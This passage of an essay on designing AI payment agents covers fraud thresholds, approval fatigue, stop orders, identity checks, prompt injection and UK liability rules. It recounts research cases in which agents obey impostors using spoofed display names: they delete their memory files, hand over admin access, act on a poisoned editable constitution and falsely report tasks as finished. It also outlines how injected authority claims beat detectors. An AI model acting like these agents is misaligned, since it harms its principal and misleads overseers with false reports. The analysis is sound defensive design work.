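*p* × *rL* > (1 − *p*) × *C*

which rearranges to

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *rL*)

Suppose a false hold costs the principal £20 in time and annoyance, and a check prevents half the loss. The threshold is 20/(20 + 20,000), or about 0.1%, for a £40,000 payment and 20/(20 + 200), or about 9%, for a £400 payment. A doubt of one in a thousand is enough to hold the large payment, but the agent should let the small one through unless it has a serious reason for suspicion.

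Some losses, such as those from sending a private message to the wrong person, have no obvious monetary value. But the threshold depends only on the ratio of *L* to *C*, so the principal can instead say how many needless questions she would answer to avoid one such mistake. If she says 500, and a check prevents half the harm, the threshold is 1/(1 + 250), or about 0.4%.

The value of *r* matters as much as the size of the loss. When the agent only asks a deceived principal whether she is sure, *r* is close to zero and the threshold is close to 100%. If a robber is in the room, *r* may be negative, in which case no value of *p* justifies a hold.

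### The base-rate problem

Few payments are fraudulent, so most flagged payments are genuine even when the detector is good. Suppose that 1 payment in 25,000 is fraudulent, and that a detector catches 90% of the frauds but also flags 1% of genuine payments. Out of a million payments, 40 are fraudulent, and the detector flags 36 of them along with about 10,000 genuine ones. The probability that a flagged payment is fraudulent is then about 0.36%, or roughly 1 in 280. If the detector flags a £40,000 payment and a £400 payment, the agent should hold the first and make the second, because this probability is well above the threshold for £40,000 and far below the threshold for £400.

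British figures allow a more realistic base rate. Banks there call it "authorised push payment fraud" when someone tricks a customer into sending money. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), from the banks' trade association, counts 486,050 such payments in 2025 through Faster Payments, the UK's system for instant transfers. Pay.UK's *Annual summary of payment statistics 2025* (2026) puts all Faster Payments that year at about 5.55 billion. So about 1 in 11,400 was fraudulent, more than twice the rate in the invented example. With the same imaginary detector (real ones may do better or worse), about one in 128 flagged payments (0.78%) would be fraudulent. If each false hold costs £20, checking a flagged payment is worthwhile when the payment is above roughly £5,100. At the invented base rate, the threshold would be about £11,100.

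Newer figures make little difference. Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026) reports 138,345 cases in the first half of 2026, about 12% more than in an average half of 2025. Each case can include several payments, so the count is not directly comparable. But Faster Payments grew by 9% in 2025, so if both trends continued, the fraud rate has barely changed.

The same data also count against holding a payment just because it is large. The average Faster Payment in 2025 was worth £872, and the average fraudulent one about £950. Without a detector or any other sign of trouble, the probability of fraud would be about 0.009%, and a check would be worthwhile only for payments above about £457,000. Holding a large payment still requires some suspicion, though much less than holding a small one.

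All these figures probably understate *p*. UK Finance counts only confirmed cases in which somebody lost money, so it misses victims who never find out and frauds that a bank stopped in time. This category also excludes payments people made by mistake, in a rage or under threat.

One base rate also cannot fit every principal. Open Banking Limited's *Open Banking Payments and Fraud Monitor June edition 2026* (2026), which covers payments that customers start through apps linked to their bank accounts, finds materially lower fraud rates for businesses than for consumers, and lower rates for recurring payments that a customer has authorised in advance than for single immediate ones. A company's agent can start with less suspicion, but it learns less from an unusual amount because, as UK Finance notes, businesses make large genuine payments so regularly that a fraudulent one is harder to spot.

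Fraudsters can exploit a threshold based on the size of each payment. Investment scams often begin with small payments that look normal. Victims of romance scams made 9.7 payments on average in 2025 and lost about £6,200 per case. If the agent has reason to suspect a romance scam, and a check on the first £400 would end it, the loss at stake is closer to £6,200 than £400. The threshold then falls from 9% to 0.64%, so a doubt of 0.78% is just enough for a hold. A thief with the principal's phone could also split £40,000 into a hundred payments of £400. The agent should therefore add up what it has recently sent to new payees before deciding that a payment is small.

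### A procedure for sorting instructions

A system can block some harmful actions without asking the principal, because nothing she requested could require them. Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, describe a system, built largely at Google, that writes a policy from the user's request before the agent reads any outside material, then blocks every step outside that policy. If the user asks for a refund to whoever sent her money last week, the agent can pay only a sender and an amount from last week's transactions. Even when an attacker was assumed to control the agent fully, these policies blocked 93–95% of attacks on one set of test tasks and 62–85% on another with longer tasks.

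The system assumes that the request really came from the user, and it does not question what she asked for. Tiffany and colleagues explain that whether a large transfer needs confirmation depends on how irreversible it is and how much risk the user accepts, which her request alone does not reveal. They leave that decision to a separate confirmation policy. A designer could build one from these steps:

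1. If the instruction is to stop, the agent stops.
2. Otherwise it estimates the loss if the command is wrong, counting a series of related commands as one.
3. It subtracts whatever the principal could get back. Deleting a folder costs her a few minutes if a backup exists, and possibly years of work if none does.
4. It adds the harm to other people, such as the co-owner of a joint account or the customers whose records are in a file.
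5. It raises or lowers its estimate of *p* according to how far the command departs from the principal's habits.
6. It estimates what waiting would cost her and others if the command is genuine.
7. It compares *p* with the threshold. If a hold is justified, it picks the quickest check that could expose the suspected problem, and sets a time by which it will act or give up.

The sums in this table are invented, and a check prevents half the loss in every case.

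| Instruction | Loss if wrong | Cost of a false hold | Hold if *p* exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay £400 to a new payee | £400 | £20 | 9% |
| Pay £40,000 to a new payee | £40,000 | £20 | 0.1% |
| Pay £40,000 just before a deadline that would cost £2,000 to miss | £40,000 | £2,000 | 9% |
| Delete ten years of photographs that have a backup | £50 | £5 | 17% |
| Delete the same photographs with no backup | £20,000 | £5 | 0.05% |

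Reimbursement complicates the third step. British victims of authorised fraud got back 65% of their losses in the first half of 2026, according to Business Quarter. But a refund from the victim's own bank only moves the loss to the bank. If the agent counted only the principal's share, it would be careless with other people's money. To work out that share, it would also have to know the reimbursement rules. The UK's compulsory scheme, for example, covers domestic transfers up to a standard limit of £85,000 but doesn't cover payments abroad.

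Harm to others also limits which checks the principal can waive. She may reasonably tell her agent never to question payments from her own account, but the agent should still check an instruction to email a stranger a spreadsheet of three hundred customers' addresses, because she cannot accept that risk on the customers' behalf.

The fifth step is the least reliable, because abuse can be habitual and a considered gift can look like theft. The agent should therefore use habit only to adjust *p*.

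The designer must also decide which software sorts the instructions. A malicious email that describes a payment as routine can mislead a language model that reads it. For this reason, AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance from Amazon's cloud computing business, recommends letting fixed rules make the final decision, based on the type of action, the time of day, the source of the request and any recent anomalies. A language model's assessment is only an optional input, which the rules re-check. But fixed rules cannot detect that a short message reveals a friend's diagnosis. A sensible compromise is to let the model's assessment make a check stricter than the rules require, but never weaker.

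AWS also allows a person to approve a pattern once, so that later actions matching it go ahead without asking her again. For example, the principal might approve payments of up to £200 a month to her electricity supplier. AWS advises limiting each approval to a specific command, set of values or resource, and making it easy to revoke. An approval to pay any bill would be too broad, since anyone can send a bill.

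### When waiting does the harm

Suppose the principal is leaving a violent partner. At 2 a.m. she tells her agent to move her savings into an account in her sole name, buy a ticket for the first train and stop sharing her location. All three instructions differ sharply from her usual behavior. Delaying them could keep her in the house until he wakes, and a careless check could be worse, because a call to the landline or an alert on a shared tablet would reveal that she is leaving. If the agent contacts another person or device, it should be one she chose for this purpose.

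A false hold here costs more than £20. If it costs as much as a check is expected to save on a bad command (*C* = *rL*), the threshold rises to 50%. If a clinic abroad will not operate on the principal's father tonight without a £40,000 deposit, and she would value the lost operation at £200,000, the threshold is 200,000/(200,000 + 20,000), or 91%. An alarm that leaves *p* at 0.78% does not justify delaying either instruction.

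Fraudsters also claim emergencies. UK Finance describes investment scammers who press their victims with time limits, and criminals who pose as a company's chief executive to demand an urgent payment. An urgent message is therefore more likely to be fraudulent, but holding it also costs more if it is genuine. Suppose the urgency raises *p* from 0.78% to 5%, and *C* from £20 to £2,000. The threshold for £40,000 rises from 0.1% to 9%, so the agent should now pay, even though the message is about six times as suspicious. A fraudster who understood this would invent an emergency every time, so the agent should look for evidence of the emergency that is older than the message, such as last week's letter from the clinic.

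The agent can often act on part of a request immediately and hold the rest. It can buy the train ticket while it checks the transfer, or pay the clinic enough to keep the appointment and send the rest in the morning. The harm from a delay also usually depends on its timing. If a payment is due at noon, holding it from 2 a.m. until 8 may do the principal almost no harm, but holding it from 11.55 could lose her the purchase.

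Every hold needs to end at some point, even if nobody answers. AWS recommends a time limit followed by a safe fallback, typically blocking the action. Blocking is right for deleting a company's database but would be wrong for the clinic's deposit, where the principal may be silent only because she is in the ambulance with her father. The designer should set the fallback for each type of instruction according to whether wrongly acting or wrongly waiting would do more damage.

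### Approval fatigue

The threshold formula treats each question separately, but people get worse at answering questions after they have answered many. The best evidence comes from coding agents. By default, Anthropic's Claude Code asked users for approval before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* cites an earlier Anthropic finding that users had approved 93% of prompts. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

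A high approval rate proves little by itself, because most commands are safe. In an Anthropic experiment with 1,053 paid testers, researchers replaced one permission prompt partway through each coding session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it, while an automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts.

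These testers had no projects of their own to protect, so developers guarding their own work might do better. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful. Anthropic was also assessing its own product, and the comparison shows how many dangerous commands the classifier missed but not how many safe ones it blocked. Even so, a catch rate of one in seven is far too low to rely on.

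If people's answers about payments worsened in the same way, fatigue could make a useful check worthless. When a check prevents 17% of the loss, the threshold for the flagged £40,000 payment is 0.29%, so the agent should hold it, given its 0.78% chance of fraud. If fatigue cut the share prevented to 5%, the threshold would rise to 0.99% and the question would no longer be worth asking. Each unnecessary question would therefore do harm beyond its £20 cost, by making the principal's answers to necessary questions less reliable.

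The number of questions an agent asks depends on how many payments it handles. With a 1% false-alarm rate, a household that makes 100 payments a month would get about one false alarm a month, and at the British base rate it would wait more than ten years for a true one. A business that makes 5,000 payments a month would get about fifty false alarms a month. Questioning only the larger flagged payments reduces the number of false alarms for both.

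Users who tire of permission prompts also find ways to remove them. Anthropic found that by June 2026 about half of command-line users of Claude Code had written rules to approve some commands automatically, and many of the rules were broad enough to permit almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

Anthropic responded by replacing most of the prompts. In August 2026 it made "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans, and in October it announced the same change for most Claude apps. A classifier reviews each action and blocks those that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. When an action is blocked, the agent looks for a safer approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the program returns to manual approval. Auto mode also ignores any user-written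 rule that would let arbitrary code run. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

Other developers have also moved away from constant prompts. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has an automatic review mode. The Google system returns blocked steps to the agent for correction, since passing them to the user would leave enforcement to her.

A classifier can replace human approval only where the danger is visible in the action. An order to delete a live database looks dangerous, but a payment to a fraudster can look identical to a payment to a builder. Automatic review is therefore better suited to catching an agent's own mistakes and injected instructions than instructions from a deceived principal.

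Claude Code's users still seem to think about some questions. They rejected 39% of the plans the agent showed them before starting work, compared with 3% of requests to approve single actions. Some probably rejected a plan because they disliked the approach, not because they had noticed a danger, but they had at least read it. A payment agent could likewise show the principal one list of every payment for her house purchase, then question only payments that depart from the list.

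### Orders to stop

The agent should obey an order to stop before checking whether it is genuine. Suppose the agent is about to send £40,000 when a message tells it to stop. If the order is genuine and the agent delays, the principal may lose the £40,000. If the order is false and the agent obeys, the principal may lose £20 worth of time restarting the payment. Even if a check were certain to expose a false order, the agent would have to be more than 99.95% sure that the order was false before questioning it (40,000/(40,000 + 20)).

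The agent itself may also be compromised. In October 2026, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, advised companies to assume that any advanced model they deploy could be compromised, partly because they cannot trace its behaviour to its training data or weights (Constantin, 2026, *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised*). An authorised person, he wrote, "should always be able to pause or shut down a model", even in the middle of a task. If an agent could demand proof of identity before stopping, a compromised agent would be judging whether the proof was good enough. Nadella also wants the controls on what a model can reach and do to sit outside the model. For a payment agent, this means the stop button should cut off the agent's access to the account without needing its cooperation.

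Nadella's word "authorised" still matters, because the word "stop" on a web page is not an order to the agent. When a stop order comes through the principal's own channel, the agent should stop first and then find out who sent it. An instruction to resume goes through the sorting procedure like any other, so a thief with a stolen phone can halt the agent more easily than restart it.

The agent must also treat a stop order as a pause rather than a cancellation. If the jealous brother tells the agent to stop the final payment on the house, the agent should pause the payment but leave it on the schedule, because cancelling it requires a separate check. A long enough pause has the same effect as cancelling, so the agent should quickly tell the principal, over an independent channel, what she will lose if the payment stays paused, and when.

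In rare cases, stopping halfway does more damage than finishing or never starting. An agent that stops after cancelling the principal's old flight but before booking the new one leaves her stranded. Interrupting an update to a device's built-in software can leave the device unable to start. Designers can prevent much of this by reordering the steps, so that the agent books the new flight before it cancels the old one. Another solution, used in databases, is to group several changes so that either all of them take effect or none do.

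For the few steps that remain, the designer should list in advance which ones the agent may finish or reverse after a stop order, and how many seconds it has. The agent must not add to the list itself, because a malfunctioning agent could then keep running by listing any step as unsafe to interrupt. The agent should start nothing new during that time, and the person should have a second control that stops it immediately, even if stopping causes damage.

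## Confirming who gave the instruction

After deciding to hold an order, the agent usually needs to find out first whether the principal sent it. It can take four steps, each of which proves less than it seems to: authenticate the account, tie the order to a task with limits, confirm large or unusual orders over an independent channel, and keep a record that nobody can alter without detection.

### Authenticating the account

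Authentication links a message to an account. UK and EU rules require "strong customer authentication" when a customer starts an electronic payment, as the law firm Freshfields (2026) explains. The customer must supply two of three kinds of evidence: something she knows, such as a PIN; something she has, such as her phone; and something she is, such as her fingerprint. For an online payment, the approval must also match a particular amount and payee, so a thief who intercepts it cannot use it to pay himself.

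Passing this check proves that somebody had the right phone and PIN. A thief who watched the principal unlock her phone in a bar and then stole it has both, and so does a principal acting under threat. Pinsent Masons, another law firm, points out that the rules assume a human starts each payment and do not suit an agent making many payments on a customer's behalf. The customer will soon tire of authenticating every payment, but if she authenticates only once, that login has to cover orders that nobody has given yet.

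Many agents also take orders through chat services and email, where people can choose the name that others see. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when somebody else uses the owner's name. They set up six agents on isolated cloud machines using OpenClaw, an open-source framework that connects a language model to messaging, files and a command line. Each agent had a human owner, and most had email accounts and talked to people on the chat service Discord. For two weeks in February 2026, twenty researchers tried to make the agents misbehave.

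One researcher repeatedly asked an agent called Ash for sensitive information about other people. Ash refused and told him to take such requests to its owner, Chris. The researcher then changed his display name to "Chris" and tried again in the same channel. Ash noticed that the account's user ID, which doesn't change with the display name, was not Chris's, and refused again.

The researcher then opened a new private channel under the same false name, where Ash had no access to the earlier conversation or the suspicions it had formed there. Ash judged ownership only by the display name and the tone of the messages. On the researcher's orders, it began preparing to shut down its system, deleted the files that held its memory, character and tool settings, took a new name and gave him administrative access.

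The case involved one agent running on one model (Kimi K2.5), so we can't tell from it how often such attacks work. But the owner's real ID was available in both channels, and the agent succeeded in the first only because it happened to compare the IDs. Shapira and colleagues recommend putting the owner's permanent user ID into the agent's standing instructions. It would be safer to have ordinary software compare the IDs before the language model reads the message. That software should also keep the reference copy of the owner's ID. These agents could edit their own instruction files, so an impostor who got past the check once could have replaced the ID there with his own.

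A stable ID identifies an account on one service. It does not show whether a message from a new email address comes from the same person, and it offers no protection if a thief takes over the account. The agent therefore needs to remember suspicious requests across every channel. If somebody fails to get the principal's files on Discord and a request for them arrives by email ten minutes later, the agent should examine it more closely, whatever name is on it.

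Obeying the false order to shut down would have done little harm if the agent had treated it as a pause. The lasting damage came from deleting the files and handing over control. An agent should never accept a change of owner, contact details or permissions without confirming it through a different channel from the one used to request it.

### Prompt injection as spoofing

Unlike the impostor on Discord, who had to message the agent directly, an attacker who uses prompt injection only has to plant an order where the agent will read it. For example, a principal might ask the agent to summarize her mail, and one letter might contain an order to forward her bank statements. If the agent obeys, it has either mistaken the letter's author for its principal or believed a false claim that she approved the order.

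The usual defence, part of OpenAI's chain of command, is to separate instructions from data. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) argue in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* that this separation cannot hold for agents doing realistic work. Suppose an email asks for a travel refund and adds that the head of department has approved it. The email may contain no hidden command, but the agent still has to determine whether the approval is real. An agent that ignores every such statement will also ignore genuine approvals.

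Two of Meta's injection detectors were tested on 4,200 pairs of business emails written to differ in a single clause. One version claimed authority, for example that company policy had already authorised the user's assistant to reply, and the other only said that an automated reply would be fine. The detectors could not tell the versions apart, scoring 0.43 and 0.59 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They were given only the emails, but whether a claim of authority is false depends on what the user has permitted.

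When users had asked only for a summary, an open model from Meta replied to 54% of the emails that claimed authority and 50% of those that did not. A version trained to resist prompt injection replied more often, to 88% and 85%. A newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, replied in under 1% of cases, but the rate rose to 96.7% when the researchers let a second model revise the emails for up to fifteen rounds. A low failure rate on fixed test messages is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe against someone who can keep trying.

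The general argument compares two situations that look identical to the agent. In one, the department head approved the refund. In the other, an attacker invented the approval, and nothing the agent can check contradicts it. The agent must therefore issue the refund with the same probability, *q*, in both. It then carries out the attack with probability *q* and blocks the genuine request with probability 1 − *q*. These error rates add up to 1, so a more cautious agent stops more attacks only by blocking more genuine requests.

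The proof is sound, but it applies only when such a pair of situations exists, which depends on what the agent can verify. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian expect such pairs to become more common as agents work more independently, but they acknowledge that digital signatures, outside records or a question to the user can help an agent tell the two situations apart. Their "always" therefore applies to an agent that must decide alone from what it has read. A payment agent that can call the department head is in a better position, but only for the claims it checks.

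An agent's memory can carry injected instructions from one day to the next. In another test on Ash, a researcher who was not its owner persuaded it to adopt a written constitution that he could still edit. He later added instructions to the document, and Ash tried to shut down other agents, removed people from the Discord server and sent unauthorised emails. Each entry in a memory that spans channels therefore needs a label stating who wrote it and who can change it.

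### Binding the instruction to a task

If an agent cannot always recognise a false instruction, the designer can limit what such an instruction can do. In the Fortune article *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money*, Luitel (2026) gives the example of a shopper who tells her agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it. The agent orders one anyway, and the purchase can pass every technical check. Many services let an application act for a user by giving it an access token, a piece of data that works like a key. The shopper may have approved the token weeks ago. The shop receives a valid token and completes the sale, while her instruction not to buy stays inside the agent company's systems.

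The remedy is to set limits for the task as well as for the account. Ashfords' *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?* (2026), an article by a British law firm, lists limits on amounts, payees, frequency, duration, sources of information and places, along with the circumstances that call for fresh confirmation. For the principal's house purchase, the limits might allow one payment of up to £40,000 to her solicitor's verified account before Friday. An email with new bank details then cannot redirect the money, even if the agent believes it.

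Explicit limits also improve the model's own behaviour. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested agents in 100 scenarios, none of which involved an attacker. In each, an email thread combined a permitted internal task with a request to write to an outsider, which nobody had approved. When the user only described what the agent could do, GPT-5.2 wrote to the outsider in 65% of cases, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user added that outside messages needed her approval, the rates fell to 12%, 0% and 0%. A rate of 12% is still far too high for moving savings, so software outside the model should enforce the most important limits, as the Google system in the previous section does.

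Past dealings help too, but less reliably. In another experiment, a user gave the agent permission for one kind of job, and a colleague then asked for something beyond it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 complied in 30% of cases when it had no history, and in 7% after it had seen the colleague make ordinary, permitted requests. Gemini 3 Pro's rate fell only from 32% to 24%. A patient attacker could also build up a harmless history first.

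Binding an order to a task proves that the action falls within limits somebody set, but not that the principal set them or that the agent translated her words into limits correctly. Luitel suggests showing her the structured version of her instruction before work starts and keeping her original words beside it, so that an investigator can later compare the two. Even perfect limits allow some mistakes, such as Ashfords's example of an agent that misreads an update and pays a genuine invoice twice.

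### Faces, voices, questions and call-backs

An order outside the limits needs confirmation from the principal herself, and people have traditionally confirmed identity by recognising a face or a voice. In January 2024 a finance employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message that seemed to come from the company's chief financial officer in Britain. It asked for secret transactions, and he suspected a fraud. He then joined a video call with convincing fakes of the chief financial officer and several colleagues. He made fifteen transfers totalling HK$200 million, about £20 million, and discovered the fraud only when he contacted head office.

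Six months later, an executive at Ferrari received messages and then a call from a man who sounded like the chief executive, Benedetto Vigna, down to his southern Italian accent. The caller wanted help with a confidential acquisition. The executive grew suspicious and asked for the title of a book Vigna had recommended to him a few days before, and the caller hung up.

Both targets had doubts. The Arup employee dismissed his after seeing familiar colleagues on a video call, but the number of colleagues was no extra proof because the same fraudsters controlled every face on the screen. The Ferrari executive asked about a private conversation, which the fraudster had not prepared for. Anyone with recordings can copy a face or voice, but a fraudster is less likely to know what two people said in private. Two cases can't show how often either method works, particularly as companies seldom publicise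 failed frauds.

The technology has improved since. In 2024 Microsoft researchers demonstrated software that animated a single photograph in real time to match a voice recording. Sarah Barrington, Emily Cooper and Hany Farid reported in 2025 that listeners took a cloned voice and the real one for the same person about 80% of the time, and correctly identified a voice as artificial only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Those results are old for this field. The US bank regulator OCC now warns that AI lets criminals impersonate people and take over accounts quickly and at scale, according to PYMNTS's *OCC Flags Extra Payment Checks as AI Aids Impersonators* (2026). A designer should assume a fraudster can fake the principal's face and voice live, and should give neither any weight as proof of identity.

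| Check | What an impostor needs to pass it |
|---|---|
| A reply on the channel that carried the order | Nothing he doesn't already have |
| A familiar face or voice | Recordings of the principal and cloning software |
| A question about her past, such as her first school | The answer, which may be online |
| A question about a recent private conversation | A record of it, perhaps on the stolen phone |
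| A call to a number she registered earlier | Control of that number |
| Approval on a second device | The device and its PIN |

Identity questions work better between two people who know each other than between a person and a software agent. Almost everything an agent knows about its principal is in messages and files, and a thief with her phone can search them faster than she can remember. A good question would be one whose answer she gave in person when she set up the agent and never wrote down. But she may have forgotten the answer two years later, and each use reveals it to anyone listening. Questions are better as a fallback for when she has lost her other devices.

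A call-back is stronger because the agent chooses the route. It must use the number she registered earlier, never one in the suspicious message, and must not accept an incoming call as a substitute. Suppose the agent thinks a £40,000 order has a 5% chance of being spoofed. If the order is genuine, she answers and confirms 90% of the time. If it is spoofed, the thief has a 1% chance of controlling the second number as well, in which case he confirms. After a "yes", the chance that the order is spoofed is

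(0.05 × 0.01) / (0.05 × 0.01 + 0.95 × 0.90) ≈ 0.06%

That is below the 0.1% threshold for a £40,000 payment, so the agent can pay. An unanswered call gives the agent almost no information. If she misses a tenth of calls whether or not she sent the order, the chance stays at about 5%. The agent should never treat silence as consent or as proof of theft.

The 1% in that sum depends on the channels being independent. Text messages, email and an approval app are effectively one channel if they all arrive on the stolen phone. Criminals also sometimes persuade a phone company to move a victim's number to a new SIM card, so a second device with its own key is safer than a phone number. A thief who cannot defeat the channel may try to replace it. He might pose as the phone's owner, tell the agent she has a new number, and order the payment an hour later. The agent should confirm any such change over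 the old channel and wait some days before relying on the new number for large payments.

The same caution applies when somebody else's details change. PYMNTS reports that when a supplier sends new bank details, the sending bank has to verify both that the name on the new account matches the supplier and that the supplier really asked for the change. A fraudster may be able to open an account in a similar name, so matching names can't replace a call to the supplier's old number.

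The confirmation should also state the amount, payee and account, and the payment system should generate that text. If the agent writes it, a prompt injection could make the agent describe a transfer to a thief as a deposit to her solicitor. Even without an attacker, several agents in *Agents of Chaos* reported finishing tasks when the state of their machines showed they had not. A second approver doesn't remove the danger if both people read the same false description.

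A confirmed call-back proves that whoever controls the second channel approved this payment. If that person is the principal, the agent can rule out spoofing and probably a mistyped amount. But she will also approve the payment if she believes a scammer posing as her banker, and she may have to approve it if a robber is listening.

### Signed mandates and records

Companies that receive a payment order from an agent must, like the agent, work out whether the customer wanted it. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) reports that banks may see what a shopping agent spent but not what the shopper authorised. With the $30 shirt, the shop has an order from the customer's account, the agent's provider has her instruction not to buy, and the payment service has the charge. All three records may be accurate, but none of them connects the charge to the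 task she set.

A signed mandate is meant to show who gave an instruction. The principal's device holds a private key and uses it to digitally sign a statement such as "one shirt, at most $30, before Friday". Anyone with the matching public key can check that the private key signed exactly those words. If the agent or a thief changes $30 to $300, the signature no longer matches.

Google announced its Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, in September 2025. In its original form, a customer who is present signs a mandate for a particular basket of goods and its price. If she wants the agent to buy later without her, she signs a mandate that sets out her conditions. A rival scheme, the Agentic Commerce Protocol from OpenAI and the payments company Stripe, gives the seller a payment token limited to that seller and a maximum amount. Another rival, Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, mainly helps shops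 recognise legitimate agents, which is useful against malicious bots but provides less evidence of what the customer wanted.

According to Luitel, AP2's records can show the limits a user approved and the information each participant received. The protocol does not specify who bears a loss, how long companies must keep the evidence, or how to retrieve it. Fuller accountability would also need a reference number that stays with the task across every company, and a check at the moment of payment. With both in place, the shop would compare the order with the signed task and refuse the sale if the two didn't match, even if the agent's token was valid.

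A signature proves only that a key was used. A thief with the phone and PIN can sign a valid mandate, and so can a deceived principal. *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, a theoretical paper by Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026), proposes giving the agent its own identity, tied to a fingerprint of its model and to time-limited authority from a human. That would help a bank detect a substitute agent, but the bank would learn nothing more about the human's state of mind.

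The record needs protection from anyone who might want to change it, including a compromised agent. One common method is to store a hash with each entry, which is a short fingerprint calculated from that entry and the previous entry's hash. If someone alters Tuesday's instruction, its hash changes and no longer matches the one used to calculate Wednesday's. Someone who controls the whole log could recalculate every hash, so the system should regularly send the latest one to another company or device. These measures make tampering detectable but don't prevent it, and they don't show whether an entry was accurate when it was recorded.

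Ashfords recommends recording the instruction, the permissions in force at the time, the information the agent relied on, the steps it took, any warning signs, and why it did or did not ask for confirmation. Anyone who reads this log can learn a great deal about the principal's spending, business relationships and financial difficulties, so the designer should limit access to it and delete it once disputes are no longer likely.

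The AI AGENT Act, which US Senator Mark Warner introduced in July 2026, would generally require agents to keep real-time records if they have authority to act for users. Luitel notes that the bill would not expressly require evidence that links those records across companies.

### When a tricked agent pays

In Britain, a victim's chance of a refund may depend on what the mandate said. *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, published in December 2026 by the London security think tank RUSI, describes a hypothetical very small business whose agent pays routine invoices under £1,000. A fraudster sends an invoice with hidden text that makes the agent use new bank details, and the money goes to the fraudster without the owner personally approving the payment.

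One of the two routes to a refund under British rules covers unauthorised payments. The bank must return the money unless it proves that the customer was grossly negligent or deliberately deceptive. Addleshaw Goddard, a law firm, says lawmakers designed this standard around human behaviour. A payment is authorised only if the payer consented, but she can consent in advance without approving each transaction. The bank can therefore argue that the owner authorised this payment when she told the agent to settle invoices. She can reply that she agreed to pay her supplier, not the person who hid text in an email.

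The other route is the compulsory refund scheme for authorised payments that result from fraud. The Payments Association's *The PSR's new fraud refund rules* reports that since October 2024, payment firms have had to refund victims within five days, up to the scheme's limit. Consumers, charities and the smallest businesses qualify. But the rules define the fraud as somebody manipulating, deceiving or persuading "a consumer", and here the fraudster deceived only software. RUSI concludes that the payment may look too authorised to qualify for the first route, and may not qualify for the second because no person was deceived.

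The Supreme Court's decision in the Philipp case does not settle the matter, because Mrs Philipp chose her payees and the business owner did not. The tricked agent also differs from the dishonest director because it is not stealing. Even if a court treated the agent like the director, the bank might not be at fault, since a valid token for £900 would have given it little reason for suspicion. Simmons & Simmons' *Payments View* (2026) summarises a more basic difficulty raised by Andrew Bailey, the Governor of the Bank of England, which is that the traditional law of agency depends on the agent being a legal person, and software is not one.

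HM Treasury's consultation *Modernising payment services regulation*, which ran from July to October 2026, acknowledges that the existing regulations predate this use of AI and asks whether the rules on consent, authentication and liability for unauthorised payments need updating. The Payment Systems Regulator planned to consult on its fraud refund policy in December 2026 and to announce its decision in May 2027. According to Addleshaw Goddard, the Mills Review of AI in financial services calls for consumers to be able to give agents limited authority that others can verify and the consumer can withdraw. It also calls for each agent to have an identity separate from its principal's. British rules do not yet define such an identity.

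Until the law is clearer, the principal's best protection is a narrow mandate. RUSI distinguishes authority to pay existing suppliers using verified bank details from wider discretion to choose who gets the money. If the business owner gave only the narrower authority and has a signed record of it, she has a much stronger argument that the payment to the fraudster was unauthorised. Software that enforced the same limit would have stopped the payment.

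## Reading signs of coercion, deception and haste

Suppose the principal answers the call-back and approves the £40,000 payment. The agent now knows that the order came from her, but not whether somebody is threatening her or lying to her, or whether she will soon regret it. The agent can look for signs in the transaction, such as a new payee, an emptied account, a demand for secrecy, or a third party who gains while she gets nothing in return. It can also look for signs in how she is acting, including her tone, her typing, the hour and any distress in her voice.

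| Sign | What may be wrong | Innocent cause |
|---|---|---|
| An emptied account | Theft, a scam or a threat | A house deposit, or a change of bank |
| A demand for secrecy | A scammer wants to keep her family out of it | A surprise party, or a plan to leave a violent partner |
| Payment of someone else's debts | Pressure at home | Generosity |
| Fear in her voice | A threat | A parent in intensive care |
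| Erratic typing | Drink, panic or another person's hands | A tremor or a cracked screen |

Transaction features are usually better evidence of coercion and deception than the victim's apparent emotions, because a criminal cannot profit without some of these features. He can coach his victim to sound cheerful, but the money still has to reach an account he can use. A woman who thinks her bank is rescuing her savings may be calm and even grateful, in which case even a flawless emotion detector would detect nothing wrong.

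Software that detects fear is also worse at detecting threats than its accuracy suggests. As an invented example, suppose 60% of threatened principals sound afraid, compared with 3% of everyone else who orders a large payment. Real fear would then multiply the odds of a threat by 20. Suppose also that the software recognises 70% of frightened voices but wrongly flags 10% of calm ones. It would flag 46% of the threatened principals and about 12% of the others, so a flag would multiply the odds by only about 4. Better software could bring that figure closer to 20 but never above it, because people are sometimes afraid for other reasons.

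Impulsive commands are the exception. A drunk principal may send her savings to an old friend she has paid many times, and only her spelling and the time of her command would look unusual.

### What banks catch

British banks stopped £1.68 billion of unauthorised fraud in 2025, according to UK Finance. That was 70p of every £1 that criminals tried to steal (Payment Expert, 2026). Most of this fraud involves card details, and a thief's purchases often differ from the cardholder's.

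Banks seem to do worse when the customer makes the payment herself. The victim's own bank identifies only 25% of authorised scams, according to Visa, which sells fraud-prevention services. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because Visa's covers cases recognised, perhaps after the money had gone, while the other covers money stopped. But a gap would still be unsurprising, since in a scam the right customer uses her own phone and PIN.

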